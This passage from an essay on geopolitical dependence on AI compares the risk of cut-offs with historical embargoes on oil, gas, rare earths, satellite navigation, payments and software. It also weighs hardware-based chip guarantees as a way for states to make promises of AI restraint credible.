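A rising state could try to prevent an attack by making its promise of restraint more believable. In the example, it needs to guarantee the declining state a little more than 0.3 tomorrow instead of 0.2. It would be willing to, since it would still end up with more than it could get from a war today.

Patell and Guest explain why most ways for the American government to promise that it will never use AI to threaten another state's survival would fail to reassure other states. If it simply announced the promise, it might later accept the damage to its reputation from breaking it in exchange for lasting dominance. Spending a lot of money to show sincerity wouldn't prove much, because an aggressive government would also pay to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. Even if today's president is sincere, the next one may not be. Placing valuable assets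 in escrow, to be forfeited if the government broke the promise, might work better, but the assets would have to be worth more to it than dominance.

Aarne and Petrie propose a technical answer. Each advanced AI chip would have a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, that could prove what the chip had been used for or block forbidden uses. The rules would be built into the hardware, and changing them would require digital signatures from most or all of the states in the agreement. A state that wanted to break the rules would have to tamper with its chips or make new ones, and other states might notice in time to react.

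Two kinds of guarantee have been proposed. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead, for example by limiting the computing power used to train a model or by requiring the leader to share access. It could also give each bloc the ability to disable much of the others' AI computing power. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader advance but stop it from building certain threatening systems, such as defences that made other states' nuclear weapons useless.

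In the example, a balance-of-power guarantee would keep the declining state's chance of winning above 0.4, the point below which it prefers to fight. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader grow stronger while limiting how it could use that strength. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer sovereignty guarantees and laggards to prefer balance-of-power guarantees. Ten years after a laggard accepted a sovereignty guarantee, the leader might have invented a threatening technology that nobody had thought to ban, and the laggard would by then have little power to renegotiate.

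The technical problems are serious. A chip can count its calculations, but it can't easily detect whether a chemistry problem is for a medicine or a weapon. Limits on computing power don't stop developers from finding more efficient methods. States already own many chips without the second processor and would have to register them. They would also need to trust the design, so rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, which would shut down if the two processors gave different results. If inspectors examined one chip in every thousand, they would have only a 63 per cent chance of finding any of a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop, so it can't help with a shift in power that happens sooner.

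A power to disable other states' chips would also spread the kind of dependence that premise 3 describes. The United States and China could each cut off the other, so neither could do so without risking retaliation. A smaller state would have that protection only if it had a vote on the rules or a veto. The producers would have little reason to give it a vote or a veto unless they needed its help to make the chips, as they need help from the Netherlands.

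## Evidence from dependence on oil, gas and rare earths

Oil, gas and rare earths (17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics) are useful comparisons with AI because, like AI, they are hard to replace quickly and a few countries dominate the supply. Suppliers have sometimes cut off countries that depended on them. Japan attacked the United States just over four months after losing American oil, whereas Germany lost Russian gas and got through the following winter with a small recession.

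### Japan and American oil

In 1941 the United States produced more than 60 per cent of the world's petroleum and supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and its army and navy could not fight for long without this oil.

The United States put pressure on Japan in steps. In January 1940 it ended a 1911 commercial treaty. In September it banned exports of scrap iron, as Japanese troops entered northern French Indochina (now Vietnam) and Japan allied with Germany and Italy. But it kept selling Japan oil. According to a U.S. State Department record, the armed forces were not ready to fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once, so officials wanted to gain time.

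In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, which brought its forces within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in response. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* (2013) explains that Japan then needed a licence to pay for each oil shipment. Roosevelt may have meant to let some oil through, but his officials never released the money. The British and Dutch also froze Japanese assets, so Japan had no other large supplier. In 2026 a licence requirement for Anthropic's models also became a complete cut-off.

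Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. To get American oil back, it would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from China and Indochina. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil, but it also wanted the United States to stop helping China, and Washington refused. Japan's leaders made the final decision to go to war on 1 December. Six days later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering while it seized South-East Asia and its oil.

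Japan had the motive for preventive war described in the previous section. It estimated that waiting until the summer of 1942 would use up half its oil reserve, and the United States was building warships much faster than Japan could.

#### Whether the embargo caused the war

The strongest evidence that the oil ban helped push Japan toward war is what Japanese officers feared. JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, notes that after the ban a belief spread in the army that Japan was in danger of running out of resources. The case also fits Copeland's theory that dependent states fight when they expect to lose their trade.

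However, Japan had already chosen to expand. At a conference on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, its leaders approved the advance into southern Indochina and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The historian Jeffrey Record, quoted in the Star-Advertiser, thinks the American measures make sense only as a way to weaken Japan before a war that Washington considered inevitable. Nakagawa identifies Japan's alliance with Germany in September 1940 and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 as points of no return for Roosevelt. Both came before the freeze, but they concern Roosevelt's thinking and don't show that Japan's leaders had decided on war.

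The embargo probably explains when Japan attacked, but it explains much less about why Japan wanted an empire. Many Japanese officers wanted one partly so that Japan would no longer need American oil and metal, and their attempt to escape dependence led to the cut-off they feared. Unlike Japan, a country that builds data centres to escape dependence on foreign AI doesn't have to invade anyone.

Japan captured the oilfields of the East Indies during the war, which eased its oil shortage for a time. But American submarines sank so many tankers that almost no oil was reaching the country by 1945.

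### The Arab oil embargo

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands, which they considered supporters of Israel. They also cut their output and planned to cut it by another 5 per cent each month until Israel withdrew from territory it had occupied in 1967. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, puts the total cut at about a quarter of Arab supply.

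The producers needed the general cut because oil is easy to redirect. Suppose the world uses 100 barrels a day, of which the embargoing producers supply 40. The target uses 10, all from them. If they stop selling to the target but keep pumping, they must sell those 10 barrels to other buyers. Those buyers then need 10 fewer barrels from other producers, and the target can buy those instead, paying only some extra shipping costs. If the embargoing producers also cut output by a quarter, the world has 90 barrels. If every country's supply shrinks in proportion, the target loses one of its 10 barrels, and the producers' friends also lose a tenth of their oil.

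Resources for the Future, an American research institute, concludes that rerouted oil spared the United States and the Netherlands any major disruption in supply during the 1973 Arab oil embargo, and that the damage came from higher prices. The price of oil quickly rose about fourfold for friends and enemies alike. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *The Oil Weapon* adds that using oil as a weapon also hurts the producers in the long run, because frightened customers will spend heavily to reduce their need for it.

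Hughes and Long (2015), in *Is there an oil weapon?*, argue that a supplier's power depends on which part of the market it controls. They divide the oil business into segments, including production, shipping and refining, and find that the United States has the most power to coerce, ahead of the oil producers, because it dominates the sea routes. The same approach suits AI, where a country might find a second supplier of models but not of the most advanced lithography machines.

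#### Who changed policy

Licklider (1988), in *The Power of Oil*, compared the policies of five governments before, during and after the embargo.

| Country | Treatment by Arab producers | Change in policy during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Embargo | Signed a European statement calling on Israel to end its occupation |
| Japan | Shared in the cuts, then "friendly" status | Threatened to reconsider its policy towards Israel, and promised aid to Arab states |
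| Canada | Embargo at first, then "neutral" status | Abstained on a UN resolution about the Palestinians that it had opposed a year earlier |
| United Kingdom | "Friendly" status | Refused to let American planes use its bases to resupply Israel |
| United States | Embargo | Little or nothing because of the oil |

Licklider thinks the refusal to allow the use of bases, which other European countries joined, was the only change that may have gone beyond words. The Dutch would almost certainly have moved towards the European position anyway, and Canada had probably already decided how to vote.

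Japan had the most to lose, since imported oil met 71 per cent of its energy needs in 1970. Arab governments apparently asked it to break diplomatic relations with Israel, end all trade with it, give Arab states military help and put pressure on the United States. Japan did none of these things. It issued a sympathetic statement on 22 November and promised up to $3.3 billion in aid, much of which it seems never to have paid, and the producers declared it friendly on 25 December. *Japanese Foreign Policy toward the Middle East 1973 to 1990* also finds that Japan's threat to reconsider relations with Israel came to nothing. But the statement annoyed the United States, Japan's military protector, which complained publicly, as the New York Times' *U.S. Says It Regrets Japan's Arab Stand* (1973) reports.

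Canada, which needed little Arab oil, moved towards the Arab position faster than its dependence would suggest. All five governments became more sympathetic to the Palestinians over the following years, and Licklider attributes much of this to the Arab states' new wealth. Exporters in the five countries did not want to offend newly rich customers. This is closer to the company lobbying described under premise 4 than to coercion.

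Governments could hold out partly because the threat did not endanger their leaders politically. Businesses in all five countries pressed for a more pro-Arab policy, but no significant party attacked its government for failing to cope, and no prominent politician changed position on Israel. The Dutch also had some leverage over their neighbours, who at first refused to share oil with them but relented partly because the Dutch threatened to stop exporting natural gas.

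No importer used force, though British documents released in 2004 show that American officials had considered seizing oilfields in the Gulf. A seizure was at least possible because the United States was a superpower and its supply lay in much weaker states.

### Russian gas and Germany

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany got more than half of its natural gas and about 30 per cent of all its energy from Russia. Most of the gas came through pipelines, and Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. A pipeline customer can't easily switch suppliers the way oil importers did in 1973.

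*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) describes how Russia reduced its gas supply to Europe over more than a year. From the summer of 2021 Russia withheld nearly a fifth of its usual pipeline deliveries, and the state company Gazprom kept Germany's largest storage site almost empty. Gas prices rose from below €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to nearly €150 in December. In March 2022 President Putin demanded payment in roubles, and Gazprom then stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria because they refused. It cut deliveries through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent in June and later to 20 per cent, then stopped them on 31 August. Underwater explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later.

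#### The forecasts and the result

In March 2022 Bachmann, Moll, Schularick and colleagues forecast that losing Russian gas would reduce Germany's output by 1 to 3 per cent in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business groups predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. The head of one industry-funded institute warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed, and the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy.

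German output grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, but fell by about half a per cent in the last quarter of that year and by 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2023.

Germany managed this by using less gas and importing more from other countries. From July 2022 to March 2023 it used about 20 per cent less than in previous years, as use fell by 26 per cent in industry and 17 per cent in households. The extra imports replaced about a third of Germany's previous consumption. Norway supplied nearly half of them, and much of the rest was liquefied gas that came through Belgian, Dutch and French ports. Germany's own new terminals supplied only about 3 per cent of previous consumption that winter, because the first did not open until mid-December.

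The pessimists had expected the damage to spread, with a shortage of gas leading to a shortage of glass, then of bottles, then of medicine. Production in industries that use a lot of gas, such as chemicals and glass, fell by up to 20 per cent, but total industrial production hardly fell. An ammonia factory may be unable to replace gas, but its customers can import ammonia. Moll and colleagues think industry leaders may have judged their own factories correctly but wrongly assumed that the whole economy was just as unable to adapt.

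Even a limited ability to replace gas with other inputs greatly reduces the output lost when supply is cut. In the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, with gas at 1 per cent of costs, a 20 per cent cut in gas reduces output by 20 per cent if nothing can replace it. If the elasticity of substitution is only 0.05, the same cut reduces output by 2.7 per cent.

Moll and colleagues are judging a forecast that two of them helped to make. They acknowledge that actual growth is not directly comparable with a forecast of losses relative to a world where the gas kept flowing. Still, a 12 per cent loss would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12 per cent, which is implausible. Total output also leaves out some of the harm. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950, and Europe got its liquefied gas by outbidding other countries, which not every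 country could do in an AI shortage.

#### Who restrained whom

Germany's purchases of Russian gas did not stop the invasion of Ukraine, although many German politicians had hoped they would make Russia a safer neighbour. Moscow may have expected Europe to give way first, and it earned more from oil than from gas and could sell the oil elsewhere. Russian gas continued to flow to Europe through Ukraine until a transit contract expired at the start of 2025. That continued trade is a problem for the liberal theory that trade promotes peace, because the theory depends on war interrupting trade.

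Gazprom lost most of its best market, Europe, and in 2023 it made its first annual loss in more than two decades. These losses came too late to influence Russia's decision to invade Ukraine.

There is better evidence that gas restrained Germany. The government kept importing Russian gas after the invasion, and many observers thought that fear of a cut-off made Berlin more cautious about helping Ukraine and imposing other sanctions. European officials also avoided giving companies clear guidance on whether to pay in roubles. But Germany halted the new Nord Stream 2 pipeline before the invasion and later sent weapons to Ukraine. Fear of a wider war may explain much of its caution, so it is hard to tell how much was due to gas.

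Moll and colleagues argue that Germany could have managed without Russian gas from April 2022. Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August and still had about 160 terawatt-hours in storage at the end of the following winter. Without those imports, it would have had about 60 left, or a quarter of its storage capacity. This estimate assumes that other supplies would have stayed the same, although an earlier cut-off would have raised prices sooner.

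If they are right, German leaders made concessions because they overestimated their dependence, like the minister in premise 4 who drops a law out of exaggerated fear of a cut-off. A government that has never tested how its hospitals and tax offices would work without their usual AI could make the same mistake.

### Chinese rare earths

#### Japan in 2010

China produced almost all of the world's rare earths in 2010, and Japan bought more than four-fifths of its supply from China. In July China cut its export quotas. In September the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had hit two of its ships near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. Japanese traders soon reported that Chinese ports were holding back rare earths. Japan released the captain on 24 September.

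The episode may not be the quick success for coercion that it appears to be. The Chinese government denied ordering a ban, and in *Did China Really Ban Rare Earth Metals Exports to Japan?* (2013), Amy King and Shiro Armstrong found no clear sign of one in Japanese port data. China had also suspended high-level talks and detained four Japanese citizens, so Japan might have released the captain even without any disruption to rare earth supplies.

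Prices of several rare earths rose more than tenfold between early 2010 and mid-2011, then lost most of the gain over the next two years. The political scientist Eugene Gholz explained the fall in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), a report for the Council on Foreign Relations. Some Chinese exporters smuggled rare earths out of the country, while others legally avoided the export quotas by mixing the metals into simple alloys that the rules did not cover. Oil refineries found they could do without some of their rare-earth catalysts, and magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium, one of the scarcest rare earths. The Japanese government helped finance Lynas, an Australian company that became the largest producer outside China.

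Low prices then undid some of this progress. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine when prices were high, went bankrupt in 2015. Japan reduced China's share of its supply to around 60 per cent, but most other countries stopped paying for alternatives once the danger seemed to have passed. An AI fallback could decline for the same reason, because it looks like a waste of money in any year when a good foreign service is not cut off.

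#### The United States from 2025

China's restrictions had a bigger effect in 2025. In April it began requiring export licences for several rare earths in retaliation for President Trump's tariffs, and shipments of rare earths and magnets slumped, as *China issues first batch of streamlined rare earth licences* reports. Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week in May. In October China announced much broader controls, which extended to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

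Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea at the end of October. China agreed to pause the October controls and, according to the White House account in Fortune (2025), to issue general licences for exports to American users and end its investigations of American chip companies. Australian Mining Review's *China suspends ban on exports to US* (2025) describes the pause on rare-earth controls as part of an exchange for American concessions. The United States halved a 20 per cent tariff and suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones. That rule was only a month old, so much of what China gained was a return to the position before the latest escalation.

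Even so, the United States changed its tariffs and export controls partly because it needed China's minerals. Judged by changes in policy, China got more from rare earths in 2025 than Arab oil producers got from most of their customers in 1973. China's demand was also easier to meet, since Trump could reverse recent measures without giving up an ally or admitting defeat in a war.

The design of the controls may also have helped. The 2010 quotas limited the total quantity exported, so a smuggler could sell to anyone. Licences require exporters to identify the buyer and the use, which lets officials hold back supplies from particular companies and learn which need the material most. Evasion is still possible. After China banned antimony exports to the United States in December 2024, unusually large amounts began to arrive there from Thailand and Mexico.

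The truce was still in force in early December 2026. On 9 November China had extended the pause on the October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated a longer-lasting deal (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). A separate suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports now runs until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), though China still forbids sales to American military users. The licence requirement of April 2025 never stopped applying to seven elements (the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)), including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the magnets in electric cars and missiles.

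When the pause began, the law firm Pillsbury noted that China had left the legal framework for its controls intact. Both that framework and the American right to reimpose the June 2026 order on Anthropic keep a threat in place even if no one repeats it.

The United States is trying to reduce the threat. In July 2025 the Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which now runs the mine that Molycorp reopened, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee should protect MP Materials from a price collapse like the one that ruined Molycorp, but a new magnet factory takes years to build.

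### Surrender, adaptation or war

The one war among these five cases is not a reliable guide to how often dependence leads to war, since historians study these cases because they became crises. A list of every country that has relied on foreign fuel would include thousands of uneventful years, an unknown number of concessions that no journalist noticed, and less famous cut-offs. Chile, for example, lost its Argentine gas in 2007 and adapted without a war. The five cases are more useful for finding out which conditions go with which response.

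| Dependent state | Other sources | What the supplier wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Almost none, except by conquest | Withdrawal from China and Indochina | War |
| Japan, 1973 | Other producers, at a much higher price | A break with Israel | A statement and promises of aid |
| Germany, 2022 | Norway and liquefied gas | Payment in roubles and less help for Ukraine | Caution, then adaptation |
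| Japan, 2010 | Stocks, smuggled goods and, later, Australia | Release of a captain | Release, then adaptation |
| United States, 2025 | Few in the short run | Lower tariffs and looser export controls | Partial concessions, while building its own supply |

Governments made concessions that were small or easy to reverse. This fits the earlier bargaining model, in which a threat works only if the target would lose more from a cut-off than from giving way. Japan could quickly issue a statement about Israel. Giving way in 1941 would have meant abandoning a war that had already killed many thousands of its soldiers, and some Japanese leaders feared a coup if they tried.

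Importers adapted best when there were other sellers and enough time to reach them. Gas deliveries to Germany fell for more than a year before they stopped, and Germany had gas in storage by then. Customers of a remote AI service had almost no warning in June 2026, and they could not have stored the service even with more warning. But connecting to a different model is much faster than building a gas terminal.

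Only Japan, in 1941, went to war with its supplier. It had a powerful navy, a government already committed to conquest, a shrinking oil reserve, and oilfields nearby that it could hope to capture. Most countries that rely on American AI have none of these, so the Japanese case gives little reason to expect a dependent state to attack its AI supplier. It is more relevant to a dispute between the two AI producers, the United States and China, over Taiwan's chip factories, although the factories would need foreign machines and materials to keep working after an invasion.

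An AI model also differs from a reserve of oil in that use does not deplete it. Every day that Japan waited in 1941, its ships and aircraft burned fuel that the country could not replace. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can use it as often as its computers allow. Until the model became badly outdated, the country's government would have less reason than Japan's did to rush into a concession or a war.

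## Evidence from dependence on satellites, payments and software

Navigation signals and payment services resemble remote AI more closely than oil does, because a country can't store them and the supplier can withdraw them within days. Encryption software is more like an open-weight model, because anyone who has a copy can make another.

### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast the time and their positions. A receiver that picks up signals from four of them can calculate its own position. Anyone can use the civilian signal for free, but until 2000 the Pentagon made it less accurate so that enemies couldn't aim weapons with it. Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to 100 metres.

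President Bill Clinton ended this policy, known as Selective Availability, on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he told civilian users to expect up to ten times the accuracy, but added that the United States could still deny GPS to a single region when its security was threatened. According to *Selective Availability*, an official American account of the policy, the government decided in 2007 to buy its next generation of satellites without the degradation feature. A later president could have reversed Clinton's decision on the older satellites, but not on the new ones.

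#### Europe's duplicate

By then Europe was building its own system, Galileo. The European Commission argued in *Galileo* (1999) that relying on GPS for safe navigation raised serious problems of sovereignty and security. It worried that a near-monopoly supplier might start charging high fees, and that Europe could not then develop an alternative quickly. It also wanted European companies to get a share of a market it thought could reach €40 billion by 2005. The Commission had explored joint control of a system with the United States, which refused, mainly for military reasons.

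Clinton's decision removed one argument for Galileo, and American pressure and funding problems nearly ended the project. In January 2002 a spokesman called it "almost dead". But Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002) reports that the European Commission still objected in March to dependence on the GPS "monopoly". Later that month, European governments agreed to fund Galileo.

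The Commission had expected to spend between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion on Galileo and to finish in 2008. Private investors did not provide the money it had hoped for, so taxpayers paid instead. *Europe's own satnav Galileo goes live* (2016), by the news agency AFP, puts the total up to 2020 at about €10 billion. The first services began in December 2016, 17 years after the project's approval, and at first depended partly on American satellites.

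Galileo may still have been good value. The European Space Agency's (ESA) *Why Europe needs Galileo* cites an estimate that 6 to 7 per cent of European GDP, about €800 billion a year, depended on satellite navigation. If losing the signal stopped a tenth of that activity (an invented figure), Europe would lose about €220 million a day, and Galileo would pay for itself by preventing about 45 days of such losses. It is also useful when there is no outage. ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026) reports that more than five billion smartphone users benefit from it.

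Europe did not become fully independent. In 2014 a Russian rocket put two Galileo satellites into the wrong orbit. The EU later used Elon Musk's SpaceX for some launches, and in January 2026 its space agency announced a contract to launch two second-generation satellites on the European Ariane 6, according to Reuters' *EU space agency signs contract to launch Galileo satellites with Ariane 6* (2026). Europe also agreed to use frequencies that American forces can jam without disrupting GPS. Sovereign AI projects that run on American chips have a similar weakness.

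#### Russia and China

Russia and China had a stronger motive to build their own satellite navigation systems, since they might one day have to fight the United States. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of its system, GLONASS, in 1982. The system reached full strength in 1995, fell into disrepair when money ran out, and regained global coverage in 2011, after Russia had spent roughly $5 billion on it over the previous decade.

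In Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a retired Chinese military official says that the United States denied China access to GPS in 1996, when China fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan as a warning and lost track of the second and third. The claim rests on one person's recollection. Selective Availability, the American feature for degrading the civilian GPS signal, could only do so everywhere at once, so the United States would have needed another method to target China alone. Whether or not the story is true, it reflects a fear that Chinese officers expressed on other occasions.

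China launched the first satellites of its BeiDou system in 2000. Reuters' *China puts final satellite into orbit to try to rival GPS network* (2020) reports that China completed the network in June 2020. Press estimates put the cost at about $10 billion.

#### What GPS suggests about AI

The United States never cut Europe off from GPS, yet Europe spent €10 billion on a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies will duplicate a vital service because the supplier's assurances are never fully credible. They think assurances about AI are even less credible because the private companies that own it answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. But shareholders generally want foreign customers. The bigger problem is that a government can forbid a company to keep its promises, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

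Frontier AI would also be harder to duplicate than satellite navigation. Galileo could arrive eight years late and still be useful because the service it had to match, accurate positioning, had changed little, but AI improves so quickly that a model eight years late would be nearly useless.

### Dollar payments and SWIFT

Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that connects more than 11,000 institutions. The money itself moves between accounts that banks hold with one another. For dollar payments, those accounts are usually at banks under American jurisdiction. A bank can still send instructions by slower means if it loses SWIFT, but it can hardly make dollar payments at all without its dollar accounts.

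Both services also produce records. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT data and searched it for payments to terrorists. The public learned of the searches only in 2006.

#### Iran

In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks to comply with EU law. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half over the next two years and its economy shrank, though a European oil embargo and American sanctions on Iran's central bank probably caused much of this decline. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and many of its banks rejoined SWIFT the next year.

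President Trump left the agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, under American pressure and against the wishes of European governments. Iran made no comparable concession this time, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against an agreed limit of 3.67. In the earlier bargaining model, a target has little reason to yield if it expects to be punished anyway, and Iran had just been punished while complying.

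The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and went to war with Iran in 2026. The two countries had been enemies since 1979, so payment sanctions are not a plausible main cause of the conflict. But after years of sanctions, they had little trade with each other left to lose.

The second round of sanctions also limited America's allies. The French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project that European law still allowed, because it couldn't risk losing access to American banks. France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up their own payment channel for trade with Iran in 2019. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. This is good evidence for premise 4, since European companies followed American policy even when their own governments didn't want them to.

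#### Russia

SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks in March 2022 under EU sanctions, and others later. The EU initially spared Gazprombank, which handled payments for gas. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, so the effect of losing SWIFT is hard to isolate. In April 2022 the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. Russia continued the war, and its economy shrank by less than 2 per cent and grew again in 2023, helped by high energy prices and military spending.

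Russia had been preparing to lose foreign payment services since 2014, when Visa and Mastercard stopped serving some Russian banks after the annexation of Crimea. It built a messaging network for banks and a domestic system for processing card payments. When Visa and Mastercard left the country in March 2022, their Russian cards stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops, because the domestic system was already handling those payments. An AI fallback would ideally also be in everyday use already, so that it could take over at once.

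#### The growth of alternatives

Sanctions have encouraged countries to look for alternatives to the dollar, but the dollar still accounted for 58.8 per cent of SWIFT payments by value in January 2026, excluding those within the eurozone, according to Swift's *RMB Tracker* (2026). China's yuan accounted for 2.4 per cent. Trade Treasury Payments' *Offshore Renminbi (RMB) payment flows and clearing centres* (2026) puts the dollar's share at 59.1 per cent in June, apparently on the same measure.

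The yuan has done better in trade finance, the credit and guarantees that exporters and importers use. Its share rose from below 2 per cent just before the invasion of Ukraine to 7 per cent by mid-2026, compared with 82.5 per cent for the dollar, according to Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026).

These figures cover only messages on SWIFT, so they miss payments that have moved elsewhere. CIPS, China's system for cross-border payments, handled 175 trillion yuan (about $24 trillion) in 2024, 43 per cent more than in 2023. But many CIPS payments still use SWIFT messages, so the growth of CIPS doesn't measure how much business SWIFT has lost.

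Customers could abandon an AI supplier much faster, because they don't need to use the same model as everyone else.

### Encryption and open-weight models

In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, but usually not with much longer ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found the correct one in eight days using about 120 workstations. The 128-bit keys available to Americans had about 300 trillion trillion (2^88) times as many possible values.

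Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but brought no charges. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry.

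The controls still did some harm before they failed. Most people use whatever protection comes with their software, so for several years many foreign users of American web browsers had weak encryption. Some products kept the old export-grade code for decades, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit it against many websites, including some American government sites. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that even if AI restrictions eventually fail, a country locked out for months or years while AI improves quickly could suffer real harm.

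#### How far the comparison goes

Open-weight models are also easy to copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at four bits each its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Kimi K3 is much harder to run than PGP, which worked on a home computer. The model's developer recommends at least 64 AI chips. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $2.6 million. A ministry could afford that, but most small companies would rent access from a cloud provider, which a government can regulate. Models also become outdated faster than good encryption programs, which can protect messages for many years, so a country relying on open-weight models needs somebody to keep releasing better ones.

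The politics may also differ from the 1990s, when American software companies mostly wanted the controls lifted. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association representing 179 founders and companies argued for continued access, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement defending open weights. But according to Woodward and Rogoyski, two leading developers of closed models were lobbying for the opposite that same week. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store the weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as a remote service.

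None of this helps much with closed models. The June 2026 order stopped people from using a service whose weights had never left the developer's control. Such an order is far easier to enforce than encryption controls, which tried to stop copies from crossing a border.

### Services that one company controls

#### Starlink in Ukraine

On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's commercial satellite network. Ukraine asked Musk for access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and the first terminals arrived within days. Ukrainian forces came to rely on them to coordinate units and operate drones.

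In September 2022 Ukraine wanted Starlink coverage near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet, and Elon Musk refused. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later accepted that there had been no coverage there. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown in parts of Ukraine, including areas near Kherson, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called that report inaccurate. Even by Musk's own account, one businessman decided whether an ally of the United States could carry out a military operation.

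Governments can bargain with access to a service that another country depends on. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink if it didn't sign an agreement about its minerals. Musk said this was false.

Events the following month are better evidence of coercion. The United States stopped military aid and intelligence sharing, and suspended Ukraine's access to US-provided commercial satellite images. It restored all three after Ukraine agreed on 11 March to a proposed 30-day ceasefire. As in the energy and mineral cases, the concession was fairly small, since the ceasefire would have begun only if Russia also agreed.

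Europe is again building a substitute, in this case for Starlink. In December 2024 the EU signed a contract for IRIS², a network of about 290 satellites that was due to start around 2030 and to cost €10.6 billion. Starlink already had more than 6,000 satellites by then.

#### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

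Microsoft does not dispute that Khan was disconnected. It says it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection, and denies ever stopping or suspending services to the court as a whole. It is unclear from the public statements who made the decision. If Microsoft did, it cut off the email of an official working in Europe because of an American order. If the court disconnected its own prosecutor to protect everyone else's access, the case is an example of advance compliance. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

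In a similar case in July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. No American order was involved, and India had imposed no sanctions of its own. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A customer may therefore have to worry about the laws of any place where its supplier does business.

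### How AI compares with the historical cases

| Supply | Can a country stockpile it? | Can it copy it? | Speed of a cut-off | Suppliers | Time to get a substitute | Can the supplier observe use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI as a remote service | No | Partly, through distillation | Hours | A few firms in two states | Days for a chatbot, longer for agents, years for a new frontier developer | Yes, including the content |
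| Open-weight AI | Yes | Yes | Existing copies keep working | Several, many of them Chinese | Days if the machines are ready | No, if run locally |
| Oil | Yes | No | Weeks | Many | Weeks for another seller, years for another fuel | Only shipments |
| Pipeline gas | For part of a winter | No | Hours | Few for each pipeline | Months for a shipping terminal | Only quantities |
| Rare earths | Yes | No | Weeks | Mostly China | Years for mines and magnet factories | Yes, through export licences |
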